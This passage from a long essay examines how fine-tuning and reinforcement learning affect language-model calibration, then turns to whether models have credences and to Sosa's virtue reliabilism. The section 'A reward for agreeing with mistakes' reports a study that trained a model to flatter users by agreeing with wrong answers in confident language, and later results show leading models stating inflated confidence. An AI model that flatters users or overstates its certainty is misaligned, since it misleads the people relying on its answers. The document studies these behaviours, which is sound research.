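The ECE improved on both measures because accuracy rose by about 11 points, which brought it closer to the high confidence. Ma and colleagues therefore base their claim that calibration got worse on the overconfidence column, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probability but fell for stated confidence. The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reported overconfidence of 0.362 is larger than the ECE of 0.248. By their formula that is impossible, since overconfidence adds up only some of the same terms. They may have divided by the number of answers in the overconfident bins rather than by all the answers. In that case, the remaining overconfident answers became worse, but there may have been fewer of them.

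The model also became worse at giving its correct maths answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. After training, the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.532, barely better than chance. But AUROC rose on three sets of programming tasks after the same kind of training, so this effect isn't general either.

In a more direct comparison, Xie and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B three kinds of further training on the same data from seven sets of questions. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the probability of the chosen label. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and measured the probability of "yes".

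| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Reinforcement learning and DPO slightly improved the ECE in this experiment, although the paper's abstract says they made confidence less reliable. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to higher accuracy. That could explain the GRPO result, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and the ECE fell by 2.8. But with DPO, the ECE fell by 4.6 points and accuracy rose by only 3.1, so some of the confidence must have moved in the right direction. The experiment can't show how much harm a first round of reinforcement learning does, because this model had already been through one.

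Most of the model's confidence values were close to 0 or 1. In another test, the model looked up documents for a trivia question only if its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%. After supervised tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

### A reward for agreeing with mistakes

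If human approval distorts confidence, rewarding flattery should distort it more. Sahoo (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. Each prompt contained a wrong answer, and the model earned 1 point for agreeing with it, lost 1 point for contradicting it, and earned up to half a point more for confident language. Another copy of the model had ordinary supervised tuning on trivia questions with correct answers.

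Sahoo then gave all the versions 1,000 MMLU questions and measured the probability of the chosen letter. The ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after supervised tuning and 0.103 after the training in flattery. A difference as large as the one between the first and last figures would arise by chance about 38% of the time, so the experiment didn't find the collapse that the paper's title describes.

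Sahoo's experiment wasn't a very strong test. Before training, the model corrected the planted mistake in two of the three prompts that Sahoo checked, and training lasted only 750 steps. The reward depended on the model's written replies to users who were wrong, while the evaluation measured letter probabilities on ordinary exam questions. A model could learn to agree with mistaken users without changing much on such questions. The result is therefore some evidence that a harmful reward can leave one measure of confidence nearly unchanged, at least after brief training.

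### Correcting the numbers afterwards

The simplest repair is temperature scaling. With two possible answers, a temperature of T divides the logarithm of the odds by T. In the earlier example, tuning raised the model's confidence from 70% to 94.5%, and a temperature of about 3.36 brings it back to 70%. But the same temperature doesn't restore the original confidence on other questions, even if the reward advantage was the same.

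| Before tuning | After tuning | After temperature scaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 88% | 64% |
| 70% | 94.5% | 70% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 78% |

The 90% answer ends up 12 points too low because the reward added a fixed amount to the log-odds, and temperature scaling divides the log-odds instead of subtracting that amount. Temperature scaling would work perfectly if the reward advantage were proportional to the original log-odds, because tuning would then have the same effect as lowering the temperature, and raising it again would undo the change.

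Something like this may explain why a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of Anthropic's RLHF model on several tasks. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* mentions that such models also had gender bias scores much like those of a base model at a lower temperature. It warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't correct. This would happen if, for example, the reward advantage varied a lot between questions. With β at 0.5, an advantage of 2 raises a 60% answer to 98.8%. That puts it above a 90% answer that had an advantage of 1, and no temperature can restore the original order.

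Temperature scaling needs a set of questions with known answers, but it doesn't reduce accuracy if developers use it only to estimate the model's confidence, because the most probable option stays the same. More flexible corrections can change the order of the options. Sahoo fitted one to 200 MMLU questions and tested it on the other 800. It reduced the ECE by 40–64% and raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3 points. The corrected ECE was 0.042 for the flattering model, 0.037 for the version with supervised tuning and 0.060 for the original model. Sahoo interprets the gap between the first two as lasting damage, but this isn't convincing because the original model's ECE was higher than both.

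A correction can also fail. Ma and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict from token probabilities whether their GRPO model's solutions were right. On the five sets of maths problems, the network's AUROC was 0.575, compared with 0.749 for the token probabilities alone, and its ECE was slightly worse.

Another option is to use a different measure of confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated confidence was much better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after temperature scaling. So damage to the calibration of one measure need not carry over to another.

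The most successful repair in these experiments was the supervised tuning by Xie and colleagues, which cut the ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. The training data included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct, so log loss directly penalized misplaced confidence. For maths, they trained the model on its own correct solutions, which raised accuracy on school maths problems from 92.5% to 94.6%. Training on the dataset's solutions instead lowered it to 83.1%. The largest drop on other tasks was 1.7 points, on trivia questions.

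### Putting calibration into the reward

Developers can also reward calibration during reinforcement learning by having the model state its confidence after each answer and scoring that confidence against whether the answer was right. Scoring by absolute error would train the model to exaggerate its confidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, claiming certainty has an expected penalty of 0.30, while reporting 70% has one of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. With squared error, which is a proper score, reporting 70% has the lower expected penalty, at 0.21 compared with 0.30 for claiming certainty.

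A method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) uses squared error. As Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, describe it, the reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence q. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)²

The best confidence to report is therefore p, which earns p² on average. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Using log loss as the penalty would not guarantee this. A model that correctly stated 60% confidence would have an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, so it could do better by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, for a reward of 0.

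In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, RLCR reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.372 to 0.139 compared with ordinary GRPO. Its average accuracy was 56.5%, which is 3.9 points below the ordinary GRPO model's 60.4% and 0.9 points below the 57.4% that model scored when it also had to state its confidence. Accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8% on one set of competition problems, though that set has only 30, and by about 5 points on one set of programming tasks.

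Ma and colleagues argue that some conflict between accuracy and calibration is unavoidable when a single reward covers both. If a model is overconfident and its correct answers tend to be its more confident ones, making correct answers more probable also raises its average confidence. They prove that training for one goal then works against the other. But the proof treats the accuracy that confidence has to match as fixed. Training raises accuracy too, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the conflict may be milder than the proof suggests.

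Their own method applies the reward for correctness only to the tokens of the solution and the reward for calibration only to the tokens that state the confidence. It reached an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, with no loss of accuracy on these tests.

The calibration reward uses absolute error, which can favor exaggerated confidence. The exaggeration is smaller here because the target is halfway between the outcome for the individual solution and the share of the eight solutions that were right. If that share is 70%, the target is 85% for a correct solution and 35% for a wrong one. A model that can't tell whether its solution is correct does best by reporting 85%, which is still too high but closer than 100%. With squared error and the same target, the best report would be 70%.

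Self-feedback training doesn't require known correct answers. Van Niekerk and colleagues had a model write ten solutions to each problem and ranked them by its confidence in the final answer, measured as the average gap in probability between the two most probable tokens. They used these rankings in place of human preferences. Writing ten solutions per problem adds computation during training, but the finished model needs no more computation to run than before.

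Rewarding confident answers ought to make a model more confident, but it can still improve calibration, partly because accuracy rises. Phi-2, a small model that was poorly calibrated on common-sense questions, went from 54.5% to 61.1% correct, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.251 to 0.196. The ECE fell by slightly less than accuracy rose, so the model may not have become any more cautious. On a set of easy science questions, another small model, Gemma 2 2B, stayed at 97% correct while its ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.051. Since only 3% of its answers were wrong, most of the original error must have been underconfidence, which greater confidence would correct.

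Gains were small or absent elsewhere. On school maths problems, the ECE of a version of Qwen 2.5 fell only from 0.429 to 0.419, while Gemma's rose slightly. In one case accuracy fell by 1.4 points. A model that is confidently wrong about a subject would also rank its wrong answers highest, and this method has no outside information to correct them.

### Leading models in 2026

Developers now rarely publish comparisons like OpenAI's graphs. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviews reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and finds no calibration results. Outside researchers have tested the calibration of some of the leading models, but only in their tuned versions.

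*ConfidenceBench* (2026), from July, reports a wide range of results, some of which are in the table.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (standard setting) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
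| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

A human tester had a lower ECE than any of the models. Newer models were mostly better calibrated than older ones from the same company, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, did very badly. Its Brier score was worse than the 0.247 it would have received by reporting 55% confidence every time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103, better than the 0.182 it would have received by always reporting its average accuracy, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

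Companies' models also differed in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a September audit in which researchers asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right only about 82% of the time. Almost all its ratings were between 90 and 100. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave a wider spread of ratings. It was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

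Overconfidence was more severe on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave each one a probability of success, then tried to solve them. The probabilities were far too high, though they tended to be higher for the problems it went on to solve. A calibrated forecaster is still calibrated on the cases it rates above 50%, so letting the model choose the problems doesn't excuse the result. As with forecaster C, someone with a record of the results could correct some of the error.

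Serious overconfidence is therefore still common in tuned models, but we can no longer safely assume that a particular leading model has it. These tests also don't show how much of the remaining error comes from tuning, because the base versions of these models aren't available for comparison. Tuning may even have improved the calibration of stated confidence. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked base models for percentages, the calibration errors were far larger than those of the best tuned models on *ConfidenceBench*, although the questions and formats differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The evidence for erosion comes mainly from token probabilities and sampled answers, and stated confidence was already poorly calibrated in the base models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested.

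## Whether the probabilities express the model's confidence about the world

A model's probabilities could match how often its answers are right without being degrees of belief, or credences, just as a thermometer can be accurate without believing anything about the weather. But Konek's condition and the reliabilist accounts of justified credence apply only to credences, so a model's confidence can't be apt in their sense unless the model has credences.

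In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street of Google Research defend three claims. When scientists say that a model is 70% confident, they usually mean it literally. Models plausibly have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. And even if models have credences, the usual measures of confidence may not detect them.

### What scientists mean

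Keeling and Street reject the reading on which a model's confidence is just the probability that certain words come next, because researchers say that models are confident about who directed a film, which isn't a claim about the next word. They also argue that many researchers want models to be honest about their own internal states, not just to produce numbers that are useful for purposes such as warning users about doubtful answers. These researchers distinguish measuring a model's confidence from merely getting calibrated numbers out of it, and one group warns that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person.

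According to Keeling and Street, when AI researchers attribute credences to a model, they mean a real state that helps cause its behaviour. They also mean the same kind of state that people have, even though a computer would realize it differently from a brain. This seems right about the research Keeling and Street quote, though an engineer who fits a temperature to past results may need only useful numbers. It also makes the claim about models quite demanding, since many economists treat credences as just a convenient summary of someone's choices.

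Models' own reports are weak evidence that they have degrees of confidence, or credences, because training teaches models to write as people do. Keeling and Street think a better argument would be that credences explain what models can do. For example, a model that moves around a simulated place using text commands, and can then describe the layout, may have credences about where things are. But it may instead have succeeded by using statistical patterns in language.

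Researchers also use probes, which are small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. Probes can classify the statements a model is processing as true or false with better than chance accuracy. Keeling and Street point out that this doesn't show that the model believes the true ones. The probe could instead be reading desires that happen to line up with the truth, although that is unlikely. Even a belief-like state might be all or nothing, with no degrees of confidence.

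### Can the usual measures detect credences?

Keeling and Street object that a model's stated confidence can't directly reveal a credence, because a program draws the number at random from the model's probabilities. A model that writes "75%" might have written "90%" on another try. This objection is not very strong by itself. A noisy measurement can still be informative, and Keeling and Street accept that many reports might cluster around the right figure.

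Repeated answers raise a different problem, because the results depend on settings the user chooses. Suppose a model gives "David Fincher" a probability of 70% and "Quentin Tarantino" 30% when someone asks who directed *Fight Club*. Fincher's share rises to about 84% if the user halves the temperature from 1 to 0.5, and falls to about 60% if the user doubles it to 2. The user can also restrict sampling to the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 60%, the model would answer "David Fincher" every time. The model itself is the same in each case, so these percentages can't all be its credence.

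Keeling and Street offer a partial reply to their own objection. A temperature of 1 is not an arbitrary choice, because the model normally learns its probabilities at that setting during training. Sampling from the full distribution, with no tokens excluded, isn't arbitrary either.

This reply works well for base models but less well for tuned ones. Anthropic's RLHF model was badly calibrated at a temperature of 1 and much better at 2.5. The temperature used in training and the temperature that makes the model calibrated would therefore give different credences. Choosing 2.5 because it fits the results would make the model's supposed credences depend on correct answers that were not available to the model.

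Keeling and Street say that, even with the right settings, there is no account of why the spread of answers should reveal a credence. Someone who is 70% confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and has no better candidate, would say "Canberra" every time, not seven times out of ten, so the spread of their answers would not reveal their confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory explains why the spread of a base model's answers should match its accuracy, but it doesn't address whether the spread is a degree of belief.

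We need a rule to turn a model's token probabilities into a credence in a claim. Keeling and Street try three such rules. A model asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club* might give 50% to "Yes", 10% to other words that mean yes, 15% to words that mean no, 12% to "Probably" and 13% to irrelevant words.

| Rule | Credence that Fincher directed it |
| --- | --- |
| Take the probability of "Yes" | 50% |
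| Add the other words that mean yes | 60% |
| Divide that by the total for yes and no | 80% |

The 50% figure excludes words like "Absolutely". With the 60% figure, the credences for yes and no add up to only 75%. The 80% figure fixes that, but it leaves out "Probably", which expresses an attitude to the claim just as "Yes" does. Including "Probably" would mean combining the word's 12% probability with the degree of confidence it conveys, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine these two scales.

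A researcher can avoid this problem by allowing only "Yes" and "No" as answers, but the effect of wording is harder to avoid. A model may give different probabilities for "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", even though the questions mean the same thing. People's survey answers also vary with wording, so small differences don't necessarily show that the model lacks a credence. But if the differences are large, there is little reason to treat any one probability as the model's confidence.

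### Where the stated number comes from

Keeling and Street wrote in 2024, when little was known about how a model arrives at a stated confidence. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes earlier experiments in which researchers added phrases such as "I'm sure" or "Wikipedia says" to prompts. The models' accuracy varied greatly, and phrases expressing high certainty lowered it. These results suggested that models' stated confidence scores imitate how people use such language rather than reflect the models' real uncertainty.

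More recent experiments have found that a model's stated confidence also depends on a signal inside it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They gave it a trivia question and its answer, followed by a request to rate its confidence. Such a model processes text in order, so its internal state just after the answer can't depend on the later request. Yet the rating rose when the researchers pushed that state in the direction typical of confident answers and fell when they pushed it the other way.

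They also copied the state from an answer with low confidence into the same position after an answer with high confidence. This lowered the rating, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swapping states between two answers with similar confidence had much less effect. To see how the model used this information later, they blocked certain connections as it produced the rating. Blocking its access to the position right after the answer changed up to 21% of ratings, while blocking its access to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did.

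The model seems to evaluate its answer automatically and use the result when someone asks for a rating. The model's state after the answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%. Changing the state just before the answer, where the model chooses the first word, had no effect on the rating. The rating therefore reflects more than how probable the words were.

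This makes pure imitation much less likely, but both explanations could be partly right. A model could learn from text which words go with which degree of certainty, and use its internal signal to choose among those words. The signal might also be an estimate of how sure a person would sound when giving that answer. If so, copying the signal from one answer to another would change the rating in the same way. A better test would use answers that people tend to give confidently but wrongly, because an estimate of correctness should be lower for those answers than an estimate of how sure people sound.

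### One signal or several

The three measures agree only in part, though they should largely agree if they all reflected one credence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers used probes to examine a model's internal state just before it answered multiple-choice questions. The probes explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in calibrated token probability. Most of what they captured about each measure was independent of the other. The paper suggests that both measures partly reflect one richer internal representation.

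The figures would fit equally well with two separate signals that happen to be in the same place. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) supports this possibility by citing Miao and Ungar, who found that calibration and stated confidence correspond to directions at right angles in a model's internal activity. A probe for one could therefore reveal little about the other. The paper calls this a "readout failure", in which the model has useful information about its accuracy but doesn't put it into words. It also reports that stated confidence was uninformative in all seven leading models tested in an earlier project. That can't be true of all leading models, because Claude Opus 4.6 did fairly well on *ConfidenceBench*.

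In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) examined what stated confidence tracks. Models answered a question and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". The models didn't know about this choice when they gave the ratings.

In four models that answered without reasoning first, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence stated in words did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65. But stated confidence was good at predicting the later choice. Over all the experiments, its AUROC for the choice was on average 0.16 higher than its AUROC for correctness, while for token probability the two were about equal. Four models that did reason first showed the same gap for stated confidence. In those models,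 however, token probability was not clearly better at predicting correctness, and stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons.

The same pattern appeared inside Gemma 4 31B. A probe of the model's state right after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly expresses the model's readiness to stand by its answer.

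Stated confidence could still be a credence. Credences are supposed to guide action, and a person's confidence is also a better predictor of what they will do than of whether they are right, especially when their judgment is poor. A state that guided the model's choices but had little to do with the truth could be a bad credence.

Kumaran tries to rule out the simpler view that stated confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness. After he removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for, the remainder still predicted the model's choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance. He argues that noise should predict neither, which is true of random errors in writing down the number. But if the estimate itself is noisy and the model uses it for both the rating and the choice, the noise will affect both, and the remainder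 would predict the choice but not correctness, as Kumaran found. The better evidence for his view is that in several cases a higher remainder went with more wrong answers, which noise alone wouldn't explain.

### Confidence in a claim or in an answer

A credence should also respond to evidence in the right way. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested this in *From Evidence to Belief* by adding different kinds of passages to questions for two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The table shows GPT-3.5's results on science questions, based on its stated confidence.

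| Passage in the prompt | Average confidence | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% |
| Supports the right answer | 94.3% | 84.1% |
| About something else | 71.4% | 53.0% |
| Conflicts with the right answer | 82.7% | 57.2% |

Confidence rose with good evidence, as it should. When the passage was about something else, confidence fell by almost 14 points, and accuracy fell by 14 points too. Kim and colleagues count the drop in confidence as a mistake, because irrelevant information shouldn't change anyone's confidence in a scientific claim. But if the number is a forecast of whether the model's answer will be right, and the passage distracted the model, then the lower confidence was correct.

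The results for conflicting passages are harder to interpret. Accuracy fell by almost 10 points but confidence by only 2.4. The model rates whatever answer it gives after reading the passage, so the small drop in confidence has two plausible explanations. The model may have given the conflict too little weight, or a misleading passage may have changed its answer, in which case high confidence in the new answer may be a reasonable response to the evidence. A fairer test would ask for the model's confidence in one claim, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, before and after it reads the passage.

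Kim and colleagues got clearer results when all the passages supported the right answer but some were more reliable than others. Both models stated higher confidence when the passage came from a reputable source rather than an anonymous post, and when it described a controlled experiment rather than a casual observation. A credence about the world ought to behave this way, but people also write about good and bad sources this way, so a model that imitates them well would do the same.

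### Text or truth

Another objection is that models have internal signals, but these do not aim at the truth. In *Virtues for AI*, the philosopher Jakob Ohlhorst argues that language models aim to reproduce the patterns in their training text. On his account, what they write is often true because true statements are often plausible and the training text is fairly accurate, so the models are at best virtuous at producing language. He compares this kind of virtue to the sharpness of a knife. By contrast, he describes IBM's Watson, built to diagnose cancer from clinical data, as a system that does aim to get things right, though only in a narrow field.

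The objection matters for Sosa's theory because what counts as success depends on the aim. An archer who wants to hit the tree behind the target isn't a bad shot for missing the target.

A common misconception shows the difference between calibration to text and calibration to facts. Suppose that 70% of the texts that answer the question "Is the Great Wall of China visible to the naked eye from the Moon?" wrongly say yes. A model calibrated to the text gives "yes" a probability of 70%, while the probability from a model calibrated to the facts depends on which other questions it treats as similar.

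Suppose there are 1,000 questions on which 70% of the texts agree. On 900 of them, the majority answer is right 95% of the time. The other 100 involve misconceptions, and the majority answer is always wrong. The table shows the probability that three models would give to the majority answer.

| Model | 900 ordinary questions | 100 misconceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated to the text | 70% | 70% |
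| Calibrated to the facts, can't spot misconceptions | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Calibrated to the facts, can spot them | 95% | 0% |

The model calibrated to the text is overconfident about the misconceptions and underconfident about everything else. Calibration to the facts doesn't correct the misconceptions unless the model has the resolution to recognize them. Without that resolution, it would assign an even higher probability to the Great Wall being visible from space than the model calibrated to the text does.

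Training on text pushes a model towards the first row. On the Great Wall question, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% has an average log loss of 0.61, while a better-informed model that gives it 5% has a loss of 2.11. Ohlhorst's objection is therefore right about what this stage of training rewards when the model sees only the question.

A model can usually learn more than the overall share of texts that say yes. Suppose 80% of the texts are casual and 85% of those say yes, while the other 20% are reference works and only 10% of those say yes. Overall, 70% say yes. To predict these texts well, a model has to distinguish the two kinds and give "yes" a probability of 85% in casual texts and 10% in reference works. So a model trained only on text can learn what careful sources say and that they differ from the rest, but this training doesn't teach it to prefer them. A model that reports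 70% is giving the share of texts that say yes, without considering how reliable those texts are, as someone who wanted the truth would.

The 70% doesn't match the evidence either. A model that reports it has not used its evidence well, because the reference works show the mistake.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a more general reply. They argue that it is a fallacy, which they call the redescription fallacy, to conclude that a model only predicts tokens because training rewards it for predicting tokens. Training explains how a system came to be, but it may produce abilities that nobody rewarded directly, such as translation. Later tuning also rewards things other than predicting tokens. Ohlhorst's claims that models can't really solve problems and aren't sensitive to their own mistakes are also out of date. As Millière and Buckner note, leading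 models have since matched or exceeded people on tests of advanced mathematics and graduate-level science. Even in 2022, Anthropic's largest model could tell many of its right answers from its wrong ones.

But avoiding the fallacy doesn't show that a model's states are about the world. According to Millière and Buckner, theories of representation usually require that an internal state carry information about the thing it represents and that the system use that information. A representation must also be able to be wrong. Many philosophers explain how it can be wrong by saying that the state has a function, which it acquired because carrying that information led to success in the past.

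The experiments on Gemma provide good evidence that the model uses its confidence signal, since changing the signal changes the rating. It is harder to show that the signal has the function of tracking the truth. Training on text selects states that help to predict words, and a state that led the model to repeat a popular mistake would still serve that purpose. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that tuning on human preferences can supply the function of tracking the truth, because people tend to prefer accurate answers and training then keeps the states that help to produce them.

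By this argument, there is less reason to think a base model's probabilities are about the world than a tuned model's, even though base models are usually well calibrated. Preference tuning may give a model's internal states the function of tracking facts, but only to the extent that it rewards truth rather than an assured tone, and it often makes the probabilities less accurate. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks rewards correct answers more directly, but only on problems that a program can check.

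### How much belief virtue reliabilism needs

Ohlhorst still thinks Sosa's account is the most promising one for AI. Most work on artificial virtue has used Aristotle's idea of a moral agent who weighs reasons, but Ohlhorst doubts that existing systems are such agents. Sosa's account mainly requires that a disposition explain a success. It also allows for auxiliary competences, which put a system in a better position to find the truth. Ohlhorst gives the example of a ChatGPT plugin that checks answers against Wikipedia. He therefore bases his view that language models have only linguistic virtues on their present aim, and he doesn't deny that a machine could have intellectual virtues.

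But Sosa identifies knowledge with apt belief, so an apt output is not enough for knowledge. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists on how they define knowledge and whether language models can have it. A definition based on intellectual virtue, which requires belief, was popular in both groups. The survey can't settle whether models meet this definition, but it suggests that Sosa is not alone in requiring belief.

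The philosopher L. A. Paul proposes a distinct concept of model knowledge. This could avoid the dispute over belief, since a new concept needn't have the same conditions. Similarly, according to Millière and Buckner, David Chalmers wants researchers to look for "generalized propositional attitudes" in models, which would resemble beliefs and desires without sharing all their human features. Either approach may describe models better than the ordinary concepts do. But a model could then have model knowledge without meeting Sosa's conditions, so the question about virtue reliabilism would remain. Keeling and Street make a similar point about credences. They say that researchers aren't attributing "schmedences" to models, meaning states that resemble credences only in certain ways.

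Cappelen and Dever, whose view Millière and Buckner also discuss, think belief is much easier to establish. They argue that people constantly and sensibly say a model answered their question, and that only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question. This may be enough to establish outright belief, but it helps little with credences, because a model that answers "Canberra" could be 60% or 95% confident.

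Herrmann and Levinstein set a stricter standard, with four conditions for a belief-like state in a model. The state should be accurate and coherent, the same method should detect it across subject areas, and the model should use it. The evidence is now strongest that models use such states, while coherence has been harder to show. In one of their studies, probes trained to recognize true statements did worse than chance on their negations. The probes had apparently learned to recognize something that often goes with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence. That may be a fault in the probes rather than in the models, but it means that the success of probes does not yet show that models have coherent beliefs.

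Virtue reliabilism probably requires less than full human belief. Sosa holds that even thermostats can perform well or badly, so a model could have a competence to produce calibrated numbers without believing anything. For the number to express an apt credence, it must also express a state that concerns the claim itself, guides what the model does, and has the function of being accurate. Sosa's definition doesn't require the model to be conscious. Greco's version is somewhat harder to satisfy, because it isn't clear what would count as a model trying to believe the truth. If credences must have the function of being accurate, a tuned model is a better candidate for having credences about the world than its base model, even when the base model is better calibrated.

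## Whether calibration is a stable disposition of the model

For Sosa, a competence is a disposition, and people keep their dispositions when they aren't using them, as a good driver is still a good driver while asleep. A model's calibration looks less durable, since it can change with the prompt, the temperature and the choice of questions while the model stays the same. To count as a competence, calibration would have to be a property of the model and not just of one way of testing it.

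### Seat, shape and situation

Sosa divides a complete competence into three parts, which he illustrates with driving. The seat is the lasting skill in the driver's brain, nervous system and body, which the driver keeps even when asleep or drunk. The shape is the driver's present condition, such as being awake, sober and alert. The situation includes the road surface and the light. A skilled driver who is awake and on a dry road has the complete competence to drive well there. On ice the same driver lacks it, although their skill and condition haven't changed.

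In *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, Sosa (2015) applies the same division to answering questions. Before answering, people should consider how good they are at such questions, whether they are alert and sober, and whether, for instance, there is enough light to see.

To find out whether someone has a lasting driving skill, we ask how well they would drive in proper shape and in a suitable situation. Carter points out in *Virtue Epistemology, Enhancement and Control* that we don't ask how they would drive on a slippery road while short of oxygen.

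For a language model, a natural first attempt at the same division looks like this.

| Part | Driver | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seat | Driving skill | The weights |
| Shape | Awake, sober, alert | Prompt format and sampling settings |
| Situation | Dry road, good light | The kind of question |

The model's weights, or parameters, stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the format and settings can change. An obscure question is a bit like a distant target.

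All three rows are open to dispute. The weights underlie all of the model's abilities, so they correspond to the driver's whole body rather than to driving skill. The seat of calibration would be whatever in the weights makes the model's probabilities match how often it is right.

Prompts are harder to classify because they come from outside the model, unlike a driver's tiredness, but change its internal state for the rest of the conversation. Some help the model much as coffee helps a tired driver. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, for instance, 20 solved examples in the prompt improved a model's calibration without changing its weights. Other prompts contain evidence about the question, which doesn't fit any of the three parts. Temperature is applied only after the model has computed its scores, so for a one-word answer a bad setting is more like an error in reporting the model's confidence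 than an impairment of the model.

Sosa also restricts how people may get into good shape. He says that the cyclist Lance Armstrong's disposition to win was no longer a competence once drugs enhanced it. Carter takes this to rule out drugs that raise people above normal healthy functioning, but not medicine that restores it. It is unclear what normal functioning would be for a model. A temperature that undoes the effects of tuning would count as medicine if the base model sets the standard, but as an enhancement if the tuned model does.

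### Which process has to be calibrated

A disposition to succeed must be a disposition to succeed at some kind of thing, which raises the generality problem that Tang faced in the case of Ida and her teacher. Conee and Feldman (1998) give the standard statement of the problem in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that it is there. Only a type of process has a success rate, and the process that led to her belief belongs to many types. Forming beliefs by sight is fairly reliable, and recognizing maples by their characteristic look is much more reliable. Her process also counts as naming the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, because the window is solid, and processes of that type usually fail. We can't use reliabilism to evaluate Smith's belief until we specify which type matters.

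Calibration has the same problem. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half about history and half about chemistry. It gives each answer with 70% confidence, and 700 are right.

| Type of process | Answers | Share right | Verdict at 70% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering questions | 1,000 | 70% | Calibrated |
| Answering chemistry questions | 500 | 55% | Overconfident |
| Answering history questions | 500 | 85% | Underconfident |
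| Answering modern history questions | 250 | 100% | Underconfident |
| Answering ancient history questions | 250 | 70% | Calibrated |

An answer about the fall of Carthage belongs to the first, third and fifth types, so the process behind it is calibrated under the first and fifth and underconfident under the third.

In one way the problem is worse for calibration than for ordinary reliability, because the average calibration error depends on how we divide the questions. Success rates of 85% and 55% average to 70% under any division. But the average calibration error is zero for the whole set and 15 points once we separate history from chemistry, because overconfidence in one subject no longer cancels underconfidence in the other. Dividing the groups further can raise the average error but never lower it. A critic who is free to choose the groups can therefore make almost any model look miscalibrated,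 and a defender can often make it look calibrated by pooling them. Multicalibration gives an engineer a method to apply once someone has supplied the groups, but it doesn't determine which groups reveal the model's disposition.

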